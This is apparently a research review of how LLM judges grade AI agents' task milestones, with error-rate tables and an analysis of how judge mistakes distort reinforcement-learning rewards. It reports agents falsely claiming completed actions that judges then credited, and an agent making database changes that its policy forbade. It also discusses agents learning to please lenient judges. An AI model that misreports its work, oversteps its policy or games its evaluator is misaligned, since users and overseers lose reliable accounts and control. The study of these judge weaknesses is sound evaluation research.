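| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |

The 27 judges had an average false-credit rate of 23% and an average false-rejection rate of 7%. Leniency was common, but four judges had a higher false-rejection rate than false-credit rate, and GPT-5.2 rejected more than a quarter of the successes.

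The hard attempts are mostly ones the annotators had disagreed about, and 70% are failures. The best judge got 69.7% of the hard attempts right, no better than a judge that always returns "failure". Since Sun and colleagues picked these attempts for being deceptive, we can infer little from these rates about ordinary ones.

Less evidence exists about single milestones, but it shows a similar pattern. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol judged individual rubric criteria. It passed 12 of the 76 that annotators failed (16%) and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed (8%). These rates are not far from the 19% and 4% that the *Odysseys* labels imply, but they may differ in ordinary use because the researchers chose the sample partly by the judge's verdicts. The judge was strict on safety criteria, where annotators overturned 7 of its 17 fails and 3 of its 84 passes.

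### How much is the model and how much the design

Rosset and colleagues report much larger differences between judges. They compared the Universal Verifier with two older systems, WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, on Microsoft's 140 labelled attempts (set 1) and Browserbase's 106 (set 2). The published versions of the three systems use different models, so the researchers also ran the older two with GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier's model.

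| Judge and model | False credit, set 1 | False rejection, set 1 | Kappa, set 1 | False credit, set 2 | False rejection, set 2 | Kappa, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
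| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The false-credit rate was at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge, at least 22% for WebJudge and almost zero for the Universal Verifier. Much of that gap comes from the underlying model. Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 cut its false credit on the first set from 45% to 10%, leaving 9 points of the gap attributable to design. GPT-5.2 was also the strictest judge in *OSReward*, so it would lower false credit in almost any system.

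The design seems to help the judge tell good attempts from bad ones. With the same model, the Universal Verifier has the highest kappa on both sets, and on the first set it has fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than WebVoyager's judge.

However, both sets probably make the verifier look better than it is. Its developer tuned it on the first. The second seems to use labels the annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasoning, since the false-rejection rate in the table (31%) is closer to the 35% measured at that stage than to the 62% measured before it.

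Judges were worse a year earlier. Lù and colleagues tested twelve in AgentRewardBench, and none had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts that each one passed were failures. This isn't the share of failed attempts that judges pass, because precision also depends on how often agents succeed. The experts' labels may have been lenient too. When Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had labelled successes, they counted 8 as failures by their own stricter standard. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot.

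### The agent's own account

Agents often report success when they have failed, and judges often repeat the claim. In one case from AgentRewardBench, an agent had to filter a list by an ID. It failed several times, then wrote that it had applied the filter. The judge repeated this in its explanation and passed the attempt. In another case, the agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.

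Sun and colleagues describe a similar case in which the agent had to run "git status". Neither the command nor its output appears in the terminal, but the judge gave a pass based on the agent's account.

They also tested how much judges depend on the text of a trajectory. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Choosing different screenshots changed only 5 to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness (6 to 9%). They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, and that this explains the leniency.

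The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the text, so the text informs judges more often than it misleads them. Most of that loss came from removing the actions, since accuracy fell by only 1.8 points when judges lost just the agent's reasoning. An action entry such as "typed dana@example.com" records what the agent did. Only a claim such as "I have emailed Dana" can be false in the way the filter case was. The direct test would be to remove only the claims and count how many failed attempts the judge still passes.

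### Work that stops just short

Accepting an incomplete task accounts for about two-thirds of all the judges' errors in *OSReward*, and at least 48% of each judge's errors. In a typical example from AgentRewardBench, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal, put it in the cart and reported exactly that. GPT-4o passed the attempt, saying the agent had "purchased" the cereal.

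This is the whole-task version of partial satisfaction, which Peng and colleagues found in verdicts on single rubric items. A good rubric removes some of these errors by making "the cereal is in the cart" and "the shop has accepted the order" separate milestones. It helps less with a condition inside a milestone, such as "cheapest". An agent that takes the first search result produces much the same screenshots as one that compares prices before choosing, and the first result might happen to be the cheapest.

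Judges can also miss a wrong value in finished work. In one spreadsheet task, the agent entered a sensible-looking formula and saved the file. The formula returned zero although the source data on the screen were not zero, and judges still passed the work.

People make these mistakes too. One of Browserbase's annotators described a task in which an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set all the right filters and sorted by price, but picked a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. The annotator passed the attempt at first because the method looked careful, and later called the general error "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

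### Evidence the judge never received

A judge can also pass a milestone without any evidence that the agent reached it. Shi and colleagues gave Scale AI's judge a financial memo that they knew to be perfect. The software that prepared the memo for the judge extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge still marked the chart items correct, even though it wrote that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text".

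Despite this free credit, the perfect memo scored only 0.5, so the judge must have rejected other items that were correct. When the team added a step in which a vision model read the charts, the score rose to 0.98. The new step also caught a mistake in an agent's memo, where a bar showed a gain instead of a loss, and that memo's score fell to 0.35. This is only one task, but it suggests that supplying missing evidence can reduce both kinds of error.

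Judges also give credit for answers that an agent makes up. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that validated an agent's answer even though nothing in the agent's trajectory supported it. The judge had seen no evidence that could justify either verdict, but judges seldom answer "uncertain". Across 28 prompt designs in that study, only 1 to 2% of answers did so.

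The *OSWorld-Pro* judge rarely marked a step as infeasible, and it may have similarly defaulted to finding no problem unless the record showed one.

### Evidence lost in a long record

Sometimes the evidence exists, but the judge doesn't use it. Sun and colleagues ran eight judges on attempts from the desktop benchmark OSWorld and found that 88% of the judges' errors were false credits. For attempts of more than 16 steps, the false-credit rate rose from 20% to 37% and accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which can't show everything the judges need to confirm in a long task.

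That explanation is incomplete. In their main experiment, judges did about equally well with one to sixteen final screenshots. The audit by Dong and colleagues also showed that OSWorld's checks, which serve as the correct answers here, reject some valid solutions. Some of the apparent false credit may therefore be deserved, perhaps especially in long tasks with many ways to finish.

A clearer example is a drawing task in LibreCAD. The agent ran into repeated errors while inserting an image, then saved the file successfully. The errors appear earlier in the record, while the last screens show a normal save, and judges passed the drawing even though it was visibly wrong. In *WindowsWorld*, windows that covered the result had a similar effect.

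Giving the judge more evidence doesn't reliably stop it from crediting wrong paths. WebVoyager's judge can receive up to 30 screenshots in one call, but it still counted more failures as successes than the Universal Verifier did with the same model. In AgentRewardBench, a GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot. Adding the accessibility tree, a text version of the page's structure, lowered it to 62.1%.

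### A lean towards agreement

Andrade and colleagues argue for a more general cause, which they call agreement bias. They ran judges on about 1,300 attempts from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, and from OSWorld. The judges accepted 80 to 96% of the successes but caught only 34 to 78% of the failures, depending on the model. The judges did not see the agent's written reasoning, so misplaced trust in the agent's account can't fully explain their leniency.

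Ignorance doesn't explain it either, because the same models gave sensible answers when Andrade and colleagues asked them in advance what a successful attempt should look like. A model might write that the agent should sort by price, then pass an attempt in which the agent never did, and give reasons why the attempt was good enough. The researchers suspect that the models' training is responsible, particularly the stage that rewards answers people like, but they didn't test this.

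Agreement bias also limits how much majority voting over repeated answers can help. On failed attempts from VisualWebArena, a single answer from the judge was right only 48% of the time, and majority voting raised the share of failures caught only from 47% to 48%.

Panels of different models do slightly better than a single judge. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point. For 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting can't identify which one.

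### Consistent and wrong

Teams often check a judge by running it twice and comparing the verdicts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. The study uses tau2-bench, in which an agent serves airline or shop customers, follows a written policy and changes database records. Two agent models made 2,160 attempts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged each one twice from the transcript.

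The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The benchmark compares the final database with a stored answer, and the judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed this comparison.

Both figures are possible because the judge passed nearly every episode, about 2,065 of 2,160 (96%) by the published counts. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the benchmark on 53.4% of episodes, so reading the transcripts improved agreement by less than 3 points, and the judge's kappa is about 0.07. The high pass rate also makes consistent verdicts likely, since two judges that each passed a random 96% of episodes would give the same verdict about 90% of the time.

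Running a judge several times on the same input measures how much chance affects its verdict, but can't reveal an error that it makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of written responses, the model that repeated its exact score more often (97.3% of the time against 92.3%) agreed less with people.

The benchmark's scoring isn't perfect either, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand. When the results were weighted to represent the full set, the benchmark matched their labels for task success 82% of the time and the judge matched them 58% of the time. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. About 43% of the episodes were failures, so the judge must have passed roughly nine in ten of them.

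In 11 of the 120, the agent made a change to the database that it should not have made. In a typical case, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so even though the policy doesn't allow it. The conversation is polite and the customer gets what they asked for, so the transcript resembles good service. The judge passed all 11 when it received a shortened transcript and 10 when it received the full one. Giving it the policy made no difference.

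A short program caught all 11 episodes by flagging any change in a task that calls for none. That result is partly circular, because an unexpected change was one of the conditions for counting an episode among the 11.

GPT-4.1 mini is an old, small model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, still passed 6 of the 11 without the policy.

### What reduces false credit, and at what price

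Most remedies make the judge stricter, so evaluating one requires measuring both how much false credit it removes and how many reached milestones it makes the judge reject. The table gives both rates before and after each change, with the balanced accuracy they imply. The judge has become better at telling success from failure if balanced accuracy rises, but only stricter if it stays level or falls.

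| Change | False credit | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Partial success" as a third answer (Andrade and colleagues, web tasks) | 64% → 53% | 10% → 10% | 63% → 68.5% |
| Expected evidence first, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Andrade and colleagues) | 45% → 24% | 6% → 12% | 74.5% → 82% |
| Expected evidence first, GPT-5 (Andrade and colleagues) | 22% → 13% | 14% → 15% | 82% → 86% |
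| Universal Verifier instead of WebVoyager's judge, same model, set 1 (Rosset and colleagues) | 10% → 1% | 44% → 32% | 73% → 83.5% |
| The same on set 2 (Rosset and colleagues) | 28% → 8% | 18% → 31% | 77% → 80.5% |
| Policy in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol (Im) | 36% → 4% | 20% → 73% | 72% → 62% |
| Extra training, Qwen3.5-9B (Sun and colleagues) | 40% → 14% | 1% → 13% | 79% → 86% |

In self-grounded verification, a method from Andrade and colleagues, the model sets the standard before it sees the attempt, as with the Universal Verifier's rubric. In the first call, the model sees the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a successful attempt should show. In the second, it judges the attempt against that description.

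With the method, all 14 model settings in the study caught more of the failures, by 8 to 25 percentage points, and the share of successes they accepted changed by between −6 and +3 points. Some of the lost successes are debatable. If an agent bought the first search result and it happened to be the cheapest, the benchmark counts a success, but the stricter judge rejects the run because the agent never checked. The gain may be smaller for a judge that already has a written milestone with a verification note, since it already gets part of this benefit.

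Whether the method is worthwhile depends on how often agents fail. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates, it removes 21 false credits per 100 failures and adds 6 false rejections per 100 successes. If agents reach 66 of 100 milestones, total errors fall from about 19 to 16. If they reach 90, errors rise from about 10 to 13. The method breaks even when agents reach about 78 of 100 milestones.

False rejections also do less harm when the agent can respond to them than when the judge only gives a final score. Andrade and colleagues let the judge interrupt an agent during VisualWebArena tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 45% to 54% with the two-step judge, compared with 46% with an ordinary one. The two-step judge wrongly objected in 7.4% of the tasks, but in most of these the agent checked its work and still succeeded. Only 0.8% of all tasks turned from success to failure.

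**Scoring with and without screenshots.** Rosset and colleagues credit the Universal Verifier's two scoring passes with catching invented claims, but they don't measure the effect of the passes separately from the rest of the design. The closest measurement is in AgentRewardBench, where Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge the agent's text with and without the final screenshot. Adding the screenshot raised precision from 60.7% to 64.5% and also reduced false rejections, with the share of successes accepted rising from 73.9% to 78.3%. These gains are small, and they come from one image and a single pass.

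The *Odysseys* judge has to cite the steps and screenshots behind its verdict, but it still credited roughly a fifth of the items that the agent missed, so citations alone don't prevent false credit. Their effect is unknown because there is no version of the judge without this requirement for comparison. Agreement bias produces explanations that sound reasonable, and Scale AI's judge passed the charts while stating that it couldn't check them.

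Under a stricter rule, the judge would return "not reached" whenever it couldn't point to evidence for the milestone. This would have prevented the unearned credit for the charts, but it would also deny credit for milestones that the agent reached without leaving a trace, such as exporting the PDF just before switching windows. Allowing the judge to answer "can't tell" would avoid that problem by sending such cases to a person or a program, provided that the judge used that answer.

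Giving the judges the policy document made no useful difference to the weaker ones in Im's study and made the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, far too strict. It caught all 11 forbidden changes but rejected 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes. The annotators also found the policy hard to apply, and their kappa for compliance was only 0.31 even after they had agreed on a common criterion. A narrower milestone, such as "the reservation is still active", would remove most of that interpretation.

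Sun and colleagues trained two small open models on judgments that several strong judges agreed on, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 attempts, most of them failures that looked like successes. The first stage produced most of the gain in accuracy. The second mainly reduced false credits but increased false rejections. On the hard attempts, the share of failures the smaller model caught rose from 14% to 58%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 98% to 66%. Because its training labels came from other judges, it may also have learned the mistakes they shared.

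## What does training on a judge's milestone verdicts achieve?

When an agent is trained on a judge's verdicts, wrong verdicts change how the agent behaves, whereas in evaluation they affect only its score. The damage depends on how the training program turns verdicts into reward and on the kinds of errors the judge makes.

### From verdicts to reward

The simplest reward is the share of milestones reached. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, extend it with optional criteria that only add reward and prohibitions that only subtract it. They work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Their formula is

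$$r = R + \alpha B - \beta V$$

where $R$ is the share of required criteria the agent met, $B$ the share of bonus criteria it met and $V$ the share of prohibitions it violated. In the invoice task, the one prohibition could be sending the budget to anyone but Dana. An agent that reaches all five milestones but copies in another colleague would then get $1 - \beta$.

This gives one score for the whole attempt, and GRPO applies it to every step. If an agent copies the files correctly but later forgets the attachment, GRPO reinforces or discourages both steps equally. Some methods therefore assign rewards to particular steps.

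ADMIRE, a method from Zheng and colleagues, recognises milestones by text similarity and rewards successful and failed attempts differently. In a successful attempt, only the steps that match a milestone earn extra reward. In a failed attempt, every step earns a reward based on the share of milestones reached, and steps that match a milestone also earn a bonus. Removing the share-based reward from failed attempts lowered the agent's performance more than any other reward change Zheng and colleagues tried, and adding it to successful attempts also lowered performance.

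Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, ask the judge which steps led to each verdict. The agent makes six attempts at a task. GPT-5.4 writes criteria from the task, then adds more after reading each attempt, including the ways in which it failed. All six attempts share the resulting list, which keeps only criteria that at least one of them failed. The reward is the number of passes minus the number of fails, divided by the number of criteria that apply. (Writing criteria to fit an attempt made the Universal Verifier's early versions lenient, but looking for failures probably protects DRACO from this.)

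Each step then gets a quality score, which is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. The update concentrates on the attempt's high-quality steps if the attempt was better than the group's average, and on its low-quality steps if it was worse.

Suppose GRPO gives −0.6 to an invoice attempt with three steps of equal length. The agent copied the files (quality 1), entered a total (quality 0.5, because one criterion that cites the step passed and another failed) and sent an email without the attachment (quality 0). Plain GRPO pushes each step by −0.6. DRACO pushes them by 0, −0.6 and −1.2, for the same total of −1.8.

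### When partial credit pays more than finishing

Rewarding an agent for the share of milestones it reaches can train it not to finish the job. Suppose the agent can handle the Explanation milestone in two ways. If it guesses why March cost more, it always reaches the other four milestones but never this one, so its share is 0.8. If it searches for the real reason, it reaches all five milestones half of the time, but otherwise runs out of steps after reaching only the Folder milestone, so its average share is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Training on the share therefore pushes the agent towards guessing, even though it never completes the job that way.

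A bonus $b$ for finishing corrects this if $b$ exceeds 0.4. With the bonus, searching earns 0.6 + 0.5$b$ on average, while guessing still earns 0.8.

Zheng and colleagues tested this balance by changing the weight of the milestone reward relative to the success reward. Their 7-billion-parameter agent completed 39.7% of the AndroidWorld tasks with no milestone reward and 44.0% with a weight of 0.3. Results stayed high up to a weight of 0.75 and declined at 0.9.

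The formula may explain the decline. If a success adds 1 to every step's reward, a high enough weight can give a step in a failed attempt more reward than an ordinary step in a successful one. In a failed attempt that reached four of five milestones, the best step receives at most 0.39 at a weight of 0.3, but up to 1.17 at a weight of 0.9. That maximum passes 1 at a weight of about 0.77, close to where the results began to fall, although this threshold would differ for tasks with more or fewer milestones.

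Pandya, Gupta and colleagues face the same problem in *Echoverse*, with a different kind of partial credit. They train web agents in copies of applications such as a bank and a booking site. One reward comes from comparing the application's database (or the agent's answer) with a stored reference. The other comes from GPT-4.1, which gives each step 1 if the action took effect and the next step builds on it. The two rewards have equal weight, so a useful step in a failed attempt gets the same reward as a wasted step in a successful one. To limit this, the last step gets nothing from the judge if the outcome is wrong, and an agent that stops with a wrong outcome loses a further 0.1.

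DRACO gives no bonus for finishing a task, but its agent still learned to finish more tasks. Partial credit does harm only where finishing a task puts other milestones at risk, and many tasks may not require that risk.

### What judge errors do to the signal

Suppose the agent reaches a milestone with probability $p$. The judge credits a fraction $t$ of reached milestones and a fraction $f$ of unreached ones. Its verdict $v$ is 1 or 0, and the expected reward is

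$$\mathbb{E}[v] = t\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for whole attempts. When $p$ rises as the agent improves, the reward rises $t - f$ times as much. As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, the average update points in the right direction, but it is weaker than with a perfect judge.

The standalone $f$ term has no effect on the average update because it raises the expected reward of every attempt at the task by the same amount, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The judge from *Odysseys* credits about 96% of reached items and 19% of unreached ones, so it would keep 96% − 19% = 77% of the signal. If an agent improved from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.6$, its expected reward would rise from 0.575 to 0.652.

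The difference $t - f$ equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the earlier comparison of ways to reduce false credit also shows how they would affect training. Describing the expected evidence first raises $t - f$ from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy document lowers $t - f$ from 0.44 to 0.23, even though it removes almost all the false credit. The GPT-4.1 mini judge that passed nearly every customer-service episode has a $t - f$ of about 0.06, so an agent would learn almost nothing from its verdicts.

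If $t - f$ differs between milestones, training also changes their relative importance. A judge might have a $t - f$ of 0.9 for the Folder milestone but only 0.3 for Explanation, where it can't easily tell the real reason from a plausible one. Progress on Explanation would then count a third as much, relative to progress on Folder, as the rubric's weights intend.

Cancellation also works only on average. Suppose four attempts all miss a milestone and the judge has an $f$ of 0.19. In 57% of such groups, the judge credits some attempts but not all. If it credits one, GRPO gives that attempt about +1.7 and the others −0.6, as it would if the success were real. These false updates point in random directions and average out over many groups, but they slow learning until then.

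GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the result again. Random false credit spreads out the rewards most when true successes are rare, and false rejections do so when successes are common. In large groups, the signal that remains, relative to a perfect judge, is

$$(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}} \qquad \text{with } q = f + (t-f)\,p$$

The table applies this to two judges with the same $t - f$ of 0.77.

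| How often the agent reaches the milestone | Lenient judge ($t$ = 0.96, $f$ = 0.19) | Strict judge ($t$ = 0.79, $f$ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 78% |
| 50% | 78% | 78% |
| 90% | 72% | 51% |

Li and colleagues recommend accepting some extra false rejections to reduce false credit. Under the first formula, this helps only if false credit falls by more than false rejections rise. The table also shows that a strict judge helps most when the agent rarely succeeds, either early in training or on hard milestones. A strict judge can become the worse choice later in training.

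### Theory against experiments

Most research on wrong rewards concerns mathematics and code, where a program or model (the verifier) checks a single answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula and states that this formula assumes the error rates are the same for every answer and the verdict depends on nothing about the answer except whether it is correct.

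Someone who knows both of the judge's error rates can correct the reward by replacing each verdict $v$ with $(v - f)/(t - f)$, where $t$ and $f$ are the fractions of reached and unreached milestones that the judge marks "reached". For the *Odysseys* judge, "reached" becomes 1.05 and "not reached" becomes −0.25, which average to 1 for reached milestones and 0 for unreached ones. Ordinary GRPO would undo this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same numbers with or without it. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after this normalization.

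The second method needs only the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. If this rate is 4%, an accepted answer gets a weight of 0.04 and a rejected one gets −0.96. Correct answers then contribute nothing on average, because the rare large penalties cancel the frequent small rewards. The agent learns by moving away from wrong answers. To estimate the rate during training, a small second model checks a random sample of rejected answers. Both methods beat uncorrected training, and the second was more stable when errors were frequent.

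*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared theory and experiments across 58 studies. The theory predicts the direction of learning well. In Rad's experiments on writing code, models learned when $t - f$ was positive, stayed the same when it was zero, and collapsed when it was negative. Even large error rates can do little harm. In Lv's experiments, reversing the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions left a $t - f$ of 0.2, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards.

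The theory is less reliable about how much damage errors do:

- A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although $t - f$ was still 0.4.
- Reversing 10% of individual rewards cost 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups cost less than 2.
- In Rad's experiments, false credit cost more than false rejection at the same $t - f$ of 0.3. The models scored 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 without errors.

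The last result fits the table above, since a model that scores about 20 even without errors seldom succeeds, and GRPO's division makes false credit more harmful when successes are rare. Gupta and Joshi also point out that slower learning lowers the final score when training stops after a fixed number of steps. Neither point explains the Llama collapse, which shows that a model's training can be more fragile than the formula predicts, so a team can't determine a safe error rate from $t - f$ alone.

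The studies agree on one exception. Errors that depend on something the agent can control, such as a phrase that always wins approval, can do far more damage than one would expect from the initial error rate.

### Does a better judge train a better agent?

Several projects have trained agents on a judge's milestone verdicts. The table shows their main results, the closest alternative reward they tried, and how they measured success (in percent).

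| Study and agent | Before → after | Closest alternative | Success measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 8B phone agent | 47.6 → 54.7 | Simpler judge, same model: 51.7 | AndroidWorld's rules |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7B phone agent | 32.8 → 44.0 | Reward for success only: 39.7 | AndroidWorld's rules |
| Gandhi and colleagues, 27B agent for everyday apps | 69.4 → 85.3 | Unit tests as reward: 80.0 | Unit tests |
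| Pandya and colleagues, 9B web agent | 58.8 → 68.0 | – | The database check, which also supplies part of the reward |
| Mehta and colleagues, 355B customer-support agent | 25.4 → 36.8 | – | Rubrics, plus outside benchmarks |

The cleanest comparison of judges comes from OS-Themis, a system by Li and colleagues that divides the judging among four model roles. One picks out steps of the trajectory as milestones and describes what each should have achieved. Another compares the screenshots before and after each milestone. A third looks for gaps and lenient criteria and sends the list back for revision. The last reads everything and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

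Li and colleagues trained phone agents with this judge and with ZeroGUI's simpler judge, using the same training settings for both. Their version of ZeroGUI's judge sees only the last two screenshots. They also tested both judges on recorded attempts, and $t - f$ for each judge can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall on phone attempts.

| Judge that supplied the reward | $t - f$ on phone attempts | 4B agent | 8B agent |
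|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| ZeroGUI, 235B model | 0.64 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| OS-Themis, 8B model | 0.72 | 50.9 | 53.4 |
| OS-Themis, 235B model | 0.84 | 51.3 | 54.7 |

The order matches the theory for both agents. A small model in the more careful design trained better agents than a model almost thirty times its size in the simple design. But AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so 3 points correspond to three or four tasks. Three judges are also too few to establish a trend.

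The experiment is stronger evidence for using better judges than for rewarding milestones, because OS-Themis combines all its findings into a single 1 or 0 for the attempt. Li and colleagues leave rewards for individual milestones to future work. Tests with parts of the system removed show that the milestones help the judge, but these tests used only recorded attempts. Removing the comparison of screenshots, for example, lowered precision from 92.8% to 77.2%.

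Another of these tests shows a risk of picking milestones from what the agent did, as OS-Themis does. When Li and colleagues removed the final role and required every selected milestone to pass, the judge accepted only 5% of the true successes. The selected milestones can include a step that went wrong and that the agent later repaired, while a rubric that describes the task's results would not include such a step.

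Gandhi and colleagues let the agent grade its own attempts instead of using GPT-5.4 as the judge. The cost of judging fell from $1,607 to $316, but the agent completed 81.1% of the tasks instead of 85.3%. On a harder set of 417 tasks, it completed nearly the same share with either judge (61.0% and 61.5%).

The self-judge was lenient. In a replay with one call per verdict, it passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and rejected only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. If GPT-5.4's verdicts are taken as correct, $t - f$ is 0.68. In training, Gandhi and colleagues reduced this leniency by asking for three verdicts and counting a pass only if all three were passes. They didn't compare either judge's verdicts with people's, so part of the disagreement may come from GPT-5.4's mistakes.

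A judge can also choose training examples instead of scoring attempts. Li and colleagues collected 15,110 attempts at phone tasks and trained two models to imitate them. Training on all the attempts made the models worse, but training on only those that OS-Themis accepted improved them by 6.9 and 5.0 points. False credit harms the model more directly here, because the model is trained to imitate every failed attempt that the judge accepts. False rejections only reduce the number of examples.

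### Milestones against a check at the end

In the DRACO experiments, an agent that never received a programmatic reward scored 85.3%, while one trained on the same unit tests used to measure success scored 80.0%. This is possible because the unit tests return only pass or fail for a whole task, so they provide no training signal when all six attempts fail.

Most of that lead disappears, however, when both agents use the same form of GRPO. DRACO also redistributes credit over steps, which the agent with the unit-test reward didn't do. Without that redistribution, DRACO scored 82.1% with criteria written during training and 81.1% with a fixed rubric. These are leads of 2.1 and 1.1 points over the unit-test reward, or about four and two of the 168 test tasks. On the harder set, the two versions scored 59.3% and 60.5%, against 59.9% with the unit tests.

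The evidence is strong that a judge can replace unit tests on these tasks, but weaker that its verdicts alone are better. Adding either specific criteria or step credit to the fixed rubric improved its result by about one point, while adding both improved it by 4.2 points. Gandhi and colleagues explain that a general rubric gives the judge little reason to cite one step over another, but they haven't checked whether the judge cites the right steps.

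ADMIRE tests the same idea without a judge, using less compute. Training with its milestones raised the larger phone agent's score by 4.3 points, or about five tasks, over training with a reward for success alone. The gain was larger on AndroidWorld's hard tasks, at 19.0% against 9.5%, but those percentages fit four and two tasks out of 21.

Zheng and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge of every step. The larger agent scored 36.2% when trained with GPT-4o's rewards, less than when only success was rewarded. The smaller agent scored 27.5%, compared with 26.7% when only success was rewarded. These results don't count much against milestone judges, because GPT-4o rated how good each step looked instead of deciding whether the agent had reached a stated result.

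Training on a model's verdicts has not been compared with training on ADMIRE's text matching for the same milestones. On 500 pairs of actions and milestones, text matching was right 81.3% of the time and GPT-4o 85.4%. About half of the pairs were true matches, so $t - f$ is roughly 0.63 for text matching and 0.71 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would therefore provide a slightly stronger signal, but it took 780 seconds to judge the 500 pairs, while text matching took 11. The pairs may include few cases where the agent took an unforeseen route, which is where text matching is weakest.

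ADMIRE still depends on a programmatic check, because it extracts milestones from attempts that AndroidWorld's rules have already marked as successful. It can't be used where no such rules exist, whereas DRACO needs no such check during training.

### How much of a gain comes from the verdicts?

Comparing an agent before and after training overstates what the judge contributed. Gandhi and colleagues trained one agent on random rewards, and it improved from 69.4% to 74.0%. A random reward has a $t - f$ of zero, so it should teach the agent nothing about the task. The improvement may come from side effects of the training procedure or from chance, since the researchers repeated the tests but not the training. Either way, the agent gained 4.6 points, compared with DRACO's 15.9, without a judge that can tell success from failure.

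In Echoverse, training with a step judge and a database check raised the score by 9.2 points on 125 held-out tasks. Pandya and colleagues didn't train an agent on the database check alone, so the step judge's contribution is unknown. The check may account for much of the gain. They kept only tasks that the starting agent solved in one, two or three of four attempts, so the check usually provides a training signal even without partial credit.

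The Echoverse score doesn't include the step judge's verdicts. For the final comparison, GPT-4.1 is given only the result and the database's reference, not the agent's screenshots or claims. An agent that had only learned to appear productive would therefore not score higher.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6 in CoreCraft, a simulated company, with GPT-5-mini judging its work against rubrics written by experts. The agent also improved on three outside benchmarks with their own graders, rising from 91.0% to 95.5% on a test of parallel tool calls, from 68.7% to 76.1% on retail customer service, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on long tasks with many tools. These gains can't come from learning CoreCraft's rubrics or GPT-5-mini's preferences, so the agent learned something general. But the study didn't compare this reward with another, so it doesn't show that the agent needed expert rubrics to learn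 it.

Before training, the rubric writers checked each criterion for both wrong passes and wrong failures. They graded a reference answer by hand and compared their verdict with the judge's. Then they edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. A judge that passes every answer fails this second test. Mehta and colleagues didn't train an agent on unchecked criteria, so the effect of these checks on the reward is also unmeasured.

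*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) more directly compares web agents trained with a method called MiRA to agents trained without MiRA's subgoal modules. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, the MiRA agents led by 7.5% in the share of tasks solved at least once in eight tries. This shows that the subgoal modules help as a group, but not how much correct verdicts on subgoals contribute. The other agents had narrowed the gap by the last phase of training, so the subgoals may speed up learning more than they raise the performance agents can eventually reach.

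*CM2* (2026) uses a judge's verdicts to train agents that use tools over several turns of conversation. It splits what the agent should do in each turn into yes-or-no criteria and requires explicit evidence for each verdict. Another language model simulates the tools, so the researchers don't have to build them. Agents trained this way consistently beat agents that only imitated examples. The two groups differed in both reward and training method, so reinforcement learning with a simpler reward might have produced some of the same gain.

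## Can an agent learn to please the judge without reaching the milestones?

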